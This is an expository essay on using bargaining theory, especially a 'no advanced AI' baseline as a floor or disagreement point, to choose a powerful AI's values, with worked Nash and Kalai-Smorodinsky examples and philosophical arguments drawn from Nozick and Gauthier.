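# A World Without Advanced AI as the Baseline for Bargaining over an AI's Values

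## Bargaining over an AI's values, and why the fallback matters

A hypothetical value bargain is an imagined negotiation among everyone a very powerful AI would affect, and its result determines what the AI pursues. A computer, possibly the AI itself, calculates the result from a model of what the participants want. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the right goals. Its mathematics comes from bargaining theory, a branch of economics that began with John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The calculation must assume what happens if the participants fail to agree. This outcome is the fallback, which economists call the disagreement point. One proposal uses a no-AI baseline, in which the fallback is what each person would have had if nobody had ever built advanced AI.

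People want different things. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked whose values the first AI systems with superhuman abilities will serve, and doubted that everyone would immediately accept any one ethical principle. An agreement is attractive because it does not require such a principle. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that people with conflicting values can still endorse common principles if they reach them through a fair process, and that this keeps any one party from imposing its view on the rest. In their account, self-interested people freely join a contract because each expects to do better in it than with their best outside option. Because they consider it generally infeasible to bring everyone together to negotiate, they want AI systems to approximate or simulate the agreement.

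The best-known related idea comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so there is a good sense in which he wants box B. Extrapolated preferences, meaning what a person would want if better informed and more reflective, apply the same reasoning to moral questions that Fred has never considered. Yudkowsky gave several reasons for building an AI around them, including that the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Another was that moral opinion has improved over the centuries, so a generation that wrote its own principles into an AI would probably preserve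 its own mistakes.

Individual wishes then have to be combined into one instruction. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote. Under his proposal, a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might override a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, has the AI act where nearly everyone's extrapolated preferences agree, for example that a machine should not turn people into paperclips. Where preferences differ, as they do about pizza toppings, the AI leaves people alone. It also explains why rivals might accept the procedure before they know what it will produce, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to settle the matter by experiment.

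When people's wishes conflict and the conflict is hard to leave alone, an AI needs a rule for trading one person's wishes against another's. Yudkowsky described this weighing mostly in words and called several of the quantities behind it ad hoc. Bargaining theory offers exact rules. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists bargaining objectives among the current methods for aligning AI with groups whose values conflict. Levine and colleagues use Nash's rule as one way to define the ideal agreement that an AI should approximate.

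### Outcomes, utilities and the acceptable set

A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes that the participants could achieve together and the disagreement point. Each outcome, including the disagreement point, is represented by a list of utilities, one number for each person. A utility measures how much a person values an outcome, on a scale that Nash based on people's attitudes to gambles. If Ana is indifferent between getting one outcome for sure and a coin toss between two others, the first outcome's utility for her is halfway between the utilities of the other two. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so doubling all of Ana's numbers would describe the same preferences, and a utility of 50 need not mean as much satisfaction for Ana as it does for Ben.

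Suppose Ana and Ben are the only two people an AI will affect, and it can bring about any pair of utilities that sums to at most 100. It could give Ana 80 and Ben 20, written (80, 20), or it could give them (50, 50) or a wasteful (30, 30), but not (60, 60). Lotteries also count as outcomes, so a coin toss between (80, 20) and (20, 80) gives them expected utilities of (50, 50).

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, by each person's own ranking. Moving from (30, 30) to (50, 50) is one. No Pareto improvement is possible from (80, 20), because Ana or Ben could gain only if the other lost. Economists call such an outcome efficient. Every pair that sums to exactly 100 is efficient, so choosing between (99, 1) and (50, 50) requires another criterion.

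The disagreement point narrows the achievable outcomes to an acceptable set, those that leave nobody below their fallback. If Ana and Ben would each have 10 without an agreement, then (85, 15) is acceptable and (95, 5) is not, since Ben would do better by refusing. Kıbrıs (2008), in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, calls this the individually rational set and derives it from the fact that an agreement in ordinary negotiation needs everyone's consent, so any participant can cause disagreement by walking away.

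### Two rules for choosing an agreement

The acceptable set usually contains many outcomes, and a bargaining rule picks one. Write $u_i$ for the utility that an outcome gives to person $i$, and $d_i$ for that person's utility at the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the acceptable outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains:

$$\max \; (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)\cdots(u_n - d_n)$$

With a fallback of (10, 10), Ana and Ben have 80 points of gain to divide. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each gains 40 and the result is (50, 50). The product of their gains is then 40 × 40 = 1,600, compared with 50 × 30 = 1,500 at (60, 40).

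The main alternative comes from the economists Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Let $m_i$ be the highest utility that person $i$ receives anywhere in the acceptable set. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which everyone receives the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

$$\frac{u_1 - d_1}{m_1 - d_1} = \frac{u_2 - d_2}{m_2 - d_2} = \cdots = \frac{u_n - d_n}{m_n - d_n}$$

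Ana could get at most 90 without pushing Ben below 10, a gain of 80, and Ben's largest possible gain is also 80. Giving each of them half of that gain leads to (50, 50) again. For two people, the rules always agree when the efficient outcomes form a straight line from the point where Ben gets only his fallback to the point where Ana gets only hers, as they do here.

Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can give different results when the frontier of possible utilities is curved. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contains a standard example in which two people divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. One person's utility equals their share. The other is averse to risk, with a utility equal to the square root of their share. Nash's rule gives the first person two thirds of the pie. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the first person about 62 percent, and each person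 then has a utility of about 0.618. Under both rules, the second person gets less than half the pie because of their aversion to risk. Kıbrıs points out that negotiators who can misreport their preferences do best under Nash's rule by pretending to be less averse to risk than they are. That tactic would fail if an AI computed the bargain from people's actual preferences and had those preferences right.

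The choice between the rules depends on which conditions a fair rule should meet. Both produce efficient outcomes, treat people in identical positions identically, and give the same answer however the utilities are scaled. Nash also required that removing options nobody chose should not change the result. Suppose that Ana and Ben have settled on (50, 50) and then learn that every outcome worth more than 50 to Ana was impossible all along. Nash's rule still selects (50, 50). Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to this condition. Under their rule, the result moves to about (37, 63), because Ana's largest possible gain has fallen from 80 to 40 while Ben's is still 80. They replaced Nash's condition with the requirement that enlarging the set of options should never hurt a person if the most that the other people could get stays the same. Adding either condition to the three shared ones singles out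 exactly one rule. Reasonable people can prefer either rule, but both measure gains from the disagreement point, so the difficulties that follow affect them equally.

### What happens when the fallback moves

Keep everything about Ana and Ben the same except the fallback.

| Fallback (Ana, Ben) | Gain left to divide | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 80 | (50, 50) |
| (40, 10) | 50 | (65, 35) |
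| (60, 50) | none | no acceptable outcome |

In the second row Ana can count on 40 without any agreement. Only 50 points of gain remain, the rule splits them equally, and Ana ends with 65. As long as the two fallbacks sum to no more than 100, Ana's final utility is

$$u_{\text{Ana}} = 50 + \frac{d_{\text{Ana}} - d_{\text{Ben}}}{2}$$

so each extra point in Ana's fallback moves half a point from Ben to Ana. A better fallback earns a larger share. The achievable outcomes treat the two of them exactly alike, which means that Ana's whole advantage at (65, 35) comes from the assumption about disagreement.

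*Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) found that under the best-known bargaining rules, a person's payoff rises when their fallback improves and everyone else's stays the same. When only Ana and Ben are bargaining, any gain for Ana along the efficient line is a loss for Ben. The paper also found that in a larger group, a better fallback for one member can help some of the others at the expense of the rest.

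These rules also do not take into account where a fallback comes from. Kıbrıs notes that two negotiations with the same achievable utilities and the same disagreement point receive the same solution, however much they differ in other respects, and that critics have attacked the theory for this. Ana gets 65 whether her fallback of 40 reflects savings or a credible threat to take what she wants from Ben. Maximizing the sum of utilities would avoid the issue, since that rule does not use a disagreement point. But adding Ana's utilities to Ben's requires a common unit, which the gambling scale does not supply, and the highest total may leave somebody worse off than with no agreement.

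The third row of the table has a different problem. Ana's and Ben's fallbacks add up to 110 points, and only 100 exist. Each fallback is possible alone, since Ana could have 60 if Ben accepted 40, and Ben could have 50 if Ana accepted 50. But when fallbacks are jointly too good, no outcome is acceptable to both sides. The formulas apply only to acceptable outcomes, so they don't help here. Dropping that restriction makes matters worse, because the product of two losses is positive. The outcome (30, 20), which leaves Ana and Ben each 30 points below their fallbacks, would score 900.

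Bargaining theorists normally rule out such cases at the start. Nash considered only situations in which both people could gain. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) formally states the minimum requirement that at least one achievable outcome must give every party no less than its fallback. Kıbrıs makes the stronger assumption that the fallback is itself achievable and that some agreement is better than it for everyone.

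Even when generous fallbacks leave room for agreement, they leave little to bargain over. At (60, 38), only 2 points remain to divide. Nash's rule splits them evenly, so Ana and Ben end at (61, 39). Another rule would give nearly the same result, because the fallback has already fixed the other 98 points.

### Where a fallback comes from

Real negotiators have a fallback, which is what would actually happen if the talks failed. In Kıbrıs's running example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over tariffs. If the talks collapse, the old tariff stays and the country remains outside the Union. Critch discusses two nations that consider deploying a powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, they may build separate systems and compete, perhaps in an arms race. The parties may misjudge how bad the fallback would be, but it is still a real possibility. Since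 it is possible, they could always have agreed to it, so in an ordinary negotiation it is natural to assume that the disagreement point is achievable.

A hypothetical bargain involves no real negotiations that could break down, so it can be unclear what would happen without an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) met this problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, which models moral theories as bargainers to study how to act when one is unsure which theory is true. They observed that no obvious fact settles what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so the theorist has to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point, and judge the choice by its results. Their candidates included the worst available result for each party, a lottery in which one randomly drawn party decides everything, and the outcome of doing nothing.

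Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, faced the same problem of choosing a fallback, for agents who might cooperate across a vast universe without communicating. One natural fallback is for each agent to pursue its own goals. Another is for each agent to choose its fallback behavior to strengthen its bargaining position, as a negotiator does by making threats. Treutlein shows that the second choice can produce agreements worse than everyone pursuing their own goals.

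The designer of a hypothetical value bargain is in the same position. Levine and colleagues measure each person's gain from a "non-cooperative baseline", and someone has to specify that baseline for a bargain that covers all of humanity. Choosing a fallback of (40, 10) over (10, 10) moves 15 points from Ben to Ana, regardless of what either of them wants or how fair the bargaining rule is. This is in tension with Yudkowsky's principle that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, so a designer who accepts the principle should give the participants a reason for the fallback that doesn't depend on the designer's own preferences. A fallback taken from an imagined world also lacks an assurance that real negotiators have, because the AI may be unable to match, for everyone at once, what each person would have had in that world. If several imagined worlds fit the designer's description,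 the fallback is also uncertain.

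## The proposal that nobody be worse off than without advanced AI

The no-AI baseline came from an online exchange about a different fallback, a lottery that puts one randomly chosen person in charge. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who publishes as davidad, suggested the lottery in August 2023. A critic objected that it would give enormous power to people who want others to suffer. In May 2024 Dalrymple replied that the winner could choose only among outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

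### A fair bargain over decisive AI projects

*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Dalrymple, 2023) describes thirteen problems and how one research plan would handle each. In the plan, people and AI systems would write a mathematical model of the world and a precise list of outcomes to avoid. An isolated superintelligent AI would then search for a course of action, which people would carry out only if a checkable proof showed it met their requirements. The AI would prevent catastrophes and perhaps do a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, which would give humanity time to work out what an AI should value in the long run. Dalrymple gave the plan about a 30 percent chance of working in time.

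The thirteenth problem is the ethics of "pivotal processes", projects powerful enough to end the period of acute danger from AI. Dalrymple wrote that such projects should come "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". There was also a practical reason for this, since engineers and governments need to feel good about the work and cooperate without hiding their goals. Dalrymple proposed accepting different models and requirements from everyone involved, then looking for the Nash solution with a random-dictator lottery as the disagreement point.

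*Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023) had already described where a bargain would fit into the plan. The developers would generate several candidate policies and calculate each stakeholder's expected utility under each one, and a "bargaining solver" would pick one. Kolly and Segerie listed questions the plan left open, including whether the stakeholders should be countries, religions, companies or generations, how much weight each should have, and how to measure what each would gain or lose.

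Those questions were still open when Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for social and political research, including research on which bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences between stakeholders. The thirteenth problem on Dalrymple's list has attracted much less work than some of the others. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which uses the list to classify research, puts four research agendas under that problem and 29 under the problem of AI goals that fail to carry over to new situations.

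### How the lottery rewards a wish to hurt people

A random-dictator lottery gives everyone an equal chance of being drawn, and the AI then does whatever the winner most wants. As a disagreement point, the lottery is only hypothetical, and each person compares possible agreements with what the lottery would be worth to them. If $x_j$ is the outcome that person $j$ would choose and there are $n$ people, person $i$'s fallback is

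$$d_i = \frac{u_i(x_1) + u_i(x_2) + \cdots + u_i(x_n)}{n}$$

The idea comes from work on moral uncertainty. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, sketched an imaginary parliament in which delegates for competing moral theories negotiate. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, developed a version with proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of winning. This protects minorities, because under majority voting 51 percent of the delegates could ignore the rest, whereas in a lottery even a small group has some chance of winning, so the others have a reason to offer it something.

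That chance is dangerous when the small group wants to hurt everyone else. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, considered what would happen if a parliament of this kind represented all of humanity and decided what a powerful AI should do. A few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. They are not bluffing to get a better deal. If their delegates vote for the maximum punishment, it has some chance of winning. The heretics' delegates can remove that chance only by offering the fanatics something they prefer to the gamble, and the fanatics would accept a lesser punishment that was nearly certain. Most of the heretics' delegates therefore vote for the lesser punishment, which can still be horrific if the AI could think of something much worse.

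Yudkowsky accepted the objection and added a note about it to Arbital's article on coherent extrapolated volition in 2023. In his example, 1 percent of people would like to create hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. Put nothing at 0, heaven at 1 and hell at −100. If the other 99 percent would all choose heaven for everyone, an ordinary person's fallback is

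$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

Ordinary people would then be better off accepting nothing than facing the lottery. Yudkowsky concluded that the 1 percent could "steal the entire future", which he considered more than enough reason to reject the lottery as a starting point.

The calculation shows what ordinary people would accept, but what they would get also depends on what the fanatics want. Suppose one person in 100 is a fanatic whose satisfaction rises in proportion to the harm that the other 99 suffer. The fanatic would refuse any agreement that was better for those 99 on average than the lottery, because it would be worse for the fanatic. Every agreement that everyone would accept therefore leaves the others at −0.01, whichever bargaining rule the AI uses. A fanatic who also wanted resources would be easier to satisfy. If owning everything would be half as satisfying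 to the fanatic as hell for the others, and everyone's utility rose in proportion to their resources, Nash's rule would give the fanatic about 4 percent of the total, which is four times an equal share.

The argument also depends on how bad an AI could make hell compared with how good it could make heaven. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the same 1 percent would lower an ordinary person's fallback only from 1 to 0.98. In general, when a fraction $p$ of the population wants hell for the rest, the fallback becomes negative once hell is more than $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as heaven is good. This ratio is 99 for 1 percent of people and about a million for one person in a million. Cederborg's argument assumes a very capable AI could reach extreme ratios, because it would be good at finding ways to make people suffer.

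### Letting the winner choose only among Pareto improvements

Cederborg raised the same objection in a comment on Dalrymple's list in April 2024. Dalrymple answered that the lottery's winner should not be able to "dictate everything", but only to choose which Pareto improvement the AI carries out, with "no superintelligence" as the baseline. Hurting heretics would not qualify, because it would make them worse off than if there were no superintelligence.

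The rule has three parts. Let $b_i$ be the utility that person $i$ would have in a world without superintelligence, and let $X$ be the set of outcomes that the AI could achieve. The acceptable set is

$$A = \{x \in X : u_i(x) \geq b_i \text{ for every person } i\}$$

Each possible winner $j$ chooses a favorite outcome $x_j$ from $A$, and averaging over the winners gives each person's fallback $d_i$, as before. The AI then carries out the outcome in $A$ that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks.

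To see how this blocks the threat, let the world without superintelligence be worth 0 to an ordinary person in Yudkowsky's example. Suppose also that the fanatics benefit enough from the AI themselves to prefer heaven for everyone to a world without it. Hell would leave ordinary people at −100, so it is outside $A$ and a fanatic who wins the draw cannot choose it. The worst that the fanatic can do to others is to leave them at 0. An ordinary person's fallback is now

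$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

instead of −0.01. Ordinary people can refuse any agreement that is worth less than 0.99 to them, so the most that the fanatics can extract from each of them falls from 1.01 to 0.01. Making hell a thousand times worse would not change these numbers, since nobody can choose it.

More fanatics would lower the fallback, but never below 0. Every outcome that a winner can choose gives person $i$ at least $b_i$, so an average of such outcomes does too. A person's bargaining position is therefore never worse than their position without superintelligence, however many people want to hurt them.

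The assumption that the fanatics prefer heaven for everyone to a world without the AI is important. Cederborg replied that some people would consider any AI that spared heretics worse than no AI, in which case there might be no Pareto improvements.

The proposal also protects only people whose baselines count. Cederborg imagined a bargain that included only Bob, who wants the half of humanity he considers heretics to suffer, and Dave, an altruist who wants people to have the best lives possible. Both might prefer a world in which the AI made the heretics' lives much worse and everyone else's much better. Dave would accept this if the average life improved enough compared with having no superintelligence. Dalrymple's phrase "all citizens" would exclude that outcome if the heretics were citizens.

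Dalrymple's original wording was less strict than the clarification, because a project could come "as close as possible" to a Pareto improvement and still leave some people worse off. Under the clarified version, the winner cannot choose an outcome that leaves even one person below the baseline.

### A minimum or a starting point for bargaining

A no-AI baseline can serve as a floor, which only rules out outcomes that would leave somebody below the baseline. It can instead serve as a disagreement point, which rules out the same outcomes and also affects how the participants divide the gains.

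If Ana would have 40 and Ben 10 without superintelligence, an equal split of (50, 50) meets the floor because both gain. But when the baseline is also the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (65, 35), as in the earlier example.

The next table separates the two uses. In the middle column, the disagreement point stays at (10, 10) and the no-AI baseline serves only as a floor. In the last column, the baseline is the disagreement point.

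| No-AI baseline (Ana, Ben) | Baseline as a floor only | Baseline as the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| (40, 10) | (50, 50) | (65, 35) |
| (60, 10) | (60, 40) | (75, 25) |

A floor makes no difference until it rules out the outcome the AI would otherwise have chosen. Raising Ana's baseline from 10 to 40 has no effect in the middle column because she would get 50 anyway. At 60, the floor rules out the equal split, and Ana gets exactly her baseline. In the last column, every increase in her baseline leaves Ben with less.

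Dalrymple's clarification uses the no-AI baseline as a floor and the lottery as the disagreement point. People's positions without AI still affect their shares under this arrangement. With a baseline of (40, 10), Ana would choose (90, 10) if she won the draw, and Ben would choose (40, 60) if he won. An equal chance of each is worth (65, 35), the same as in the last column. Ana and Ben are equally likely to win, but Ana's higher baseline limits what Ben can take from her. The same thing happens in the other two rows.

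In this example, bargaining can't improve on the lottery because the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line. A curved frontier leaves more room for improvement. Suppose again that two people divide a pie, one with utility equal to their share and the other with utility equal to the square root of theirs, and that both would have utility 0 without superintelligence. Each has an even chance of winning the whole pie in the lottery, so the lottery is worth 0.5 to each. The Nash solution with the lottery as the starting point gives the first person a utility of about 0.63 and the second about 0.61, so both prefer it to the lottery.

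A designer may want to promise only that nobody loses, without giving a larger share to people who would have been better off anyway. One way is to use a disagreement point that comes from neither the baseline nor a lottery over the acceptable set. Another is to rule out every outcome that leaves someone below the baseline, then choose among the rest by a rule that needs no disagreement point.

### By a person's own ranking or by their well-being

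Dalrymple wanted projects to be improvements for people both "by their own lights" and from "a depersonalized well-being perspective". The first phrase refers to a person's own ranking of outcomes, which is what the utilities in a bargain represent. Dalrymple did not define the second. It can naturally be read as measuring how well each person's life goes by a common standard, such as health or happiness. It could also mean total well-being, regardless of whose it is. But a total can rise while some people lose badly, so a floor for every individual has to use the measure of each person's well-being.

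The two measures can give different results for the same person. Suppose an AI cures Carla's painful illness, but she believes it has a duty to punish heretics and would rather it had never existed. Her well-being is higher than without AI, but she is worse off by her own ranking. Her preference is nosy, meaning that it is about how other people live or fare. Now suppose Daniel gladly gives up some of his comfort so that the AI can do more for his daughter. He is better off by his own ranking, although his well-being is lower.

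If the floor depends on preferences, Carla can reject the outcome and Daniel accepts his. If it depends on well-being, Carla's objection has no force, while Daniel's sacrifice is forbidden even though he wants to make it. Let $w_i$ stand for person $i$'s well-being and $w_i^0$ for what it would be without superintelligence. Taken strictly, Dalrymple's wording requires both conditions for every person:

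$$u_i(x) \geq b_i \quad \text{and} \quad w_i(x) \geq w_i^0$$

This would remove Carla's outcome and Daniel's. It protects each person in more ways and leaves fewer outcomes to choose from.

Using well-being would also require somebody to decide what makes a life go well. People disagree about that, and a bargain was attractive partly because it avoided such disputes. Using preferences avoids the problem but counts hostile wishes along with all the others. Using extrapolated preferences might help, since Carla could change her mind about heretics after learning more and thinking longer, but she might not. The choice between well-being and preferences makes little difference for the torture that Dalrymple's clarification addressed, because the victims would both suffer and object.

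### In expectation or in the actual outcome

The results of an AI project are uncertain, so a promise that nobody will be worse off could apply to people's prospects or to what actually happens to them. A guarantee in expectation requires each person's probability-weighted average utility to be at least their baseline, while a guarantee in outcome requires each person's utility to be at least their baseline in every possible result.

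With a baseline of (40, 10), a coin toss between (100, 0) and (20, 80) makes both Ana and Ben better off in expectation, with an expected value of (60, 40). But either outcome leaves one of them below their baseline, Ben in the first and Ana in the second.

The distinction matters for Dalrymple's defense against fanatics. Under a guarantee in expectation, a fanatic who won the draw could choose a gamble with a 0.99 percent chance of hell and a 99.01 percent chance of heaven. On Yudkowsky's numbers its expected value to an ordinary person is

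$$0.9901 \times 1 + 0.0099 \times (-100) = 0.0001$$

which is slightly better than the 0 they would have without superintelligence. The fanatic could not choose hell outright but could still impose a serious risk of it. To exclude hell completely, the floor has to apply to every possible result.

There is nevertheless a good argument for guaranteeing only that nobody's expected utility is lower than it would be without the AI. The utility scale already reflects how each person feels about gambles, so anyone whose expected utility rises would choose the risk over going without the AI. People accept surgery for the same reason. A strict guarantee would forbid a cure for cancer if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a patient who would otherwise have lived. Bargaining theory also uses expected utilities, and Kolly and Segerie describe a solver that compares policies by them. But the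 argument is weaker for people who lose the gamble, because they end up worse off than without AI, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

Even a very cautious AI could not keep a strict promise to everyone. Dalrymple's own plan does not assume that anyone can prove an unlucky coincidence will never cause a catastrophe, and relies on proofs that limit the probability of one. The same approach could apply to the floor, by requiring that each person's chance of ending below their baseline be no more than some small number $\varepsilon$:

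$$P(u_i < b_i) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every person } i$$

If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1 percent, this would rule out the fanatic's gamble and permit the cancer cure. Some people could still lose, however. If all 8 billion people faced the full 0.1 percent risk, about 8 million would be expected to end up worse off than without superintelligence.

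## The moral argument for measuring from a world without AI

Dalrymple called it an ethical obligation to propose AI projects that come close to fair Pareto improvements, but did not say where the obligation comes from. Most entries in *A list of core AI safety problems* point to other work on the problem. For this one the pointer is "moral philosophy?", with a question mark. Philosophers have long argued about when one person's actions leave another worse off, and their work suggests the following case for a no-AI baseline:

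1. Building a very powerful AI is an act done to everyone.
2. An act done to people without their consent should not leave them worse off.
3. People are worse off if they fare worse than they would have if nobody had done the act.
4. Therefore, the AI's values must leave everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it.

The conclusion supports only a floor, so someone could accept the whole argument and still object to using the baseline as a disagreement point.

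Premise 1 is plausible for an AI that could decide the future of the world, because people could not opt out of living under it as they can opt out of using most inventions. In a comment on Dalrymple's list, Cederborg described the position of Steve, who has no special influence over the project. The AI will adopt some goals that concern Steve, but he has no meaningful say in them and is very vulnerable if they are hostile. A translation program does not put anyone in that position, so the argument does not automatically extend to ordinary AI products.

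### Harm without consent

Premise 2 is too strong as a general rule. A new bakery can ruin the old one across the street, but few people think its owner needs the old baker's permission to open. Governments also raise taxes and build roads that leave some citizens worse off. A defense of the premise needs a reason that applies to a powerful AI but not to these cases.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick defended a narrower rule in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), where he considered how a person can come to own something that nobody owned before. John Locke had argued in the seventeenth century that people could acquire land by working on it, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others. In Nozick's version of this condition, the Lockean proviso, taking an unowned thing creates no permanent right to it if it leaves people who can no longer use the thing worse off, unless the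 taker compensates them. So a traveler who reaches the only water hole in a desert first may not claim it and charge any price.

Cohen points out in *Nozick on Appropriation* that full private ownership includes almost unlimited rights to sell a thing or leave it to one's heirs, so once someone has acquired it, its later transfer raises no real problem. This is why first acquisition matters so much. Control of a decisive AI would be at least as important, since whoever had it first could decide what everyone else owned afterward.

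The proviso concerns a person's overall position. The French socialist Charles Fourier argued that civilization had taken away people's freedom to gather, graze animals and hunt, and so owed everyone a guaranteed minimum. Nozick replied that it would owe compensation only to people it had left worse off overall. Similarly, under a no-AI floor, a translator who loses her profession to AI but gains better health and a higher income has no claim if she prefers her life as a whole to the one she would have had without AI.

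Unlike the no-AI floor, Nozick's proviso exempts competition. A manufacturer who takes a rival's customers does not violate the proviso, however badly the rival does. Under the floor, an outcome in which AI ruins a shopkeeper is unacceptable unless the shopkeeper gains enough in other ways to make up for the loss.

Nozick's theory offers some grounds for being stricter about AI. He thought free markets would not violate the proviso, but he treated protective agencies, which are in effect private police forces, differently from other businesses. Such an agency can become a monopoly because it "wields force in situations of conflict" and does not merely compete. Nozick also held that people who forbid others to do risky things owe them compensation for the disadvantages of the ban. An AI that stopped anyone from building a dangerous rival would be much more like a dominant protective agency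 than an ordinary business. Premise 2 is therefore easier to defend if it covers only acts that put people under a power they cannot escape.

### Worse off than they would be how?

Premise 3 depends on what would have happened otherwise, and Nozick knew this was a weak point. He asked of his own proviso, "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?" He answered only that the baseline needed more detailed investigation than he could give it.

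Nozick's examples show why the answer matters for AI. In one, someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. This leaves nobody worse off if nobody else would have found it. But over time it becomes more likely that somebody would have, so Nozick suggested limiting the finder's rights, perhaps by restricting the right to leave the substance to heirs. He wanted patents to expire for a similar reason, after roughly the time that independent discovery would have taken.

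Suppose that a company builds a powerful AI two years before its competitors would have. If the company had held back, people would have lived without such an AI for two years and then had a competitor's. If Premise 3 is applied to the company's own act, the baseline is that world, not one in which advanced AI never exists.

A no-AI baseline requires treating everyone's building of advanced AI as a single act. There is a good reason to do this. Suppose three companies each build an equally harmful system. Each can truthfully tell Ben that he would be no better off if it alone had stopped. Yet together they make him much worse off, and a rule that excused each of them would not protect him. The difficulty is that no single company or government could have produced the baseline world just by holding back, so it is hard to say who owes Ben anything. This is less of a problem for a rule about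 what an AI should value, because such a rule can protect Ben without dividing the blame.

In *Drawing the Baseline* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the philosopher Richard Arneson raised a more basic objection to baselines of this kind. He was responding to Gerald Gaus, who proposed that a political order must be acceptable to every reasonable person. An order could count as acceptable to a person if they consider it better than having no government. Arneson found this baseline arbitrary. Anyone who considered all government immoral could then block every proposal, although many people regard having no government as horrible. He saw no good reason to prefer inaction whenever people cannot unanimously agree on an action.

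Someone with a fatal disease that only an advanced AI could cure might make the same complaint about a no-AI baseline. The usual answer is that harming people is worse than failing to help them, so those who build an AI owe more to the people it would hurt than to those who would die without it. Premises 2 and 3 depend on this distinction, so a reader who thinks that letting someone die is as bad as killing them has little reason to accept the argument.

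### Gauthier's rule for what people may bring to the table

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) turned Nozick's proviso about property into a condition on bargaining. He tried to derive morality from what rational, self-interested people would agree to, and argued that they must not start bargaining from gains they made at each other's expense.

Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains the test. Ana worsens Ben's situation if he fares worse than he would in her absence. She improves her own situation through him if she fares better than she would in his absence. Gauthier's proviso forbids her to do the second by doing the first. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are their actual utilities, and $u_A^{-B}$ is what Ana would have if Ben were absent, she violates the proviso roughly when

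$$u_B < u_B^{-A} \quad \text{and} \quad u_A > u_A^{-B}$$

and her gain comes from the interaction that harms him. Both conditions are necessary. If Ana lives upstream from Ben and dumps waste in the river, she harms him but gains nothing from his being there, so she does not violate the proviso.

Gauthier rejected two other starting points. The economist James Buchanan started from the outcome of a struggle without laws, much like Thomas Hobbes's state of nature. The two sides raid each other and spend effort on defense until neither can do better by changing tactics. The economist John Harsanyi started from a threat point, at which each side carries out its most effective threat.

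To see the difference, suppose Ana and Ben can again share up to 100 points if they cooperate. Each would have 20 if the other were absent, and Ana is stronger.

| What happens without an agreement | Fallback (Ana, Ben) | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| They have nothing to do with each other | (20, 20) | (50, 50) |
| Ana raids Ben's farm and he defends it | (25, 5) | (60, 40) |
| Ana burns Ben's crops at some cost to herself | (15, −25) | (70, 30) |

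Burning the crops is worse for Ana than raiding them, but it hurts Ben so much more that the threat earns her a larger share.

Gauthier argued that Ben would have no reason to honor an agreement reached under such pressure. In a passage quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), he imagined someone who seizes the products of his labor and then proposes a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Torek explains that Gauthier also thought Buchanan's threat to resume fighting was empty, because fighting benefits nobody, and that paying off a raider would invite more raids.

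Compliance matters less in a hypothetical value bargain, because the AI could enforce the result. But the bargain could still encourage raids, because people would have a reason to take whatever they could beforehand if they expected the AI to reward it.

### Removing a person and removing a technology

The no-AI baseline excludes threats that depend on AI, just as Gauthier's starting point excludes threats that depend on Ana's presence. If Ana controls the AI and could use it to ruin Ben, that power does not count in her favor, because she does not have it in the baseline world.

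But Gauthier imagines Ben's situation without Ana, which frees him from everything she does to him. The no-AI baseline removes only a technology, so Ana is still there and still stronger than Ben. If she would raid his farm in a world without AI, the no-AI baseline is (25, 5), which is Buchanan's starting point rather than Gauthier's. The proposal therefore excludes gains from coercion with AI but keeps gains from any other kind of coercion.

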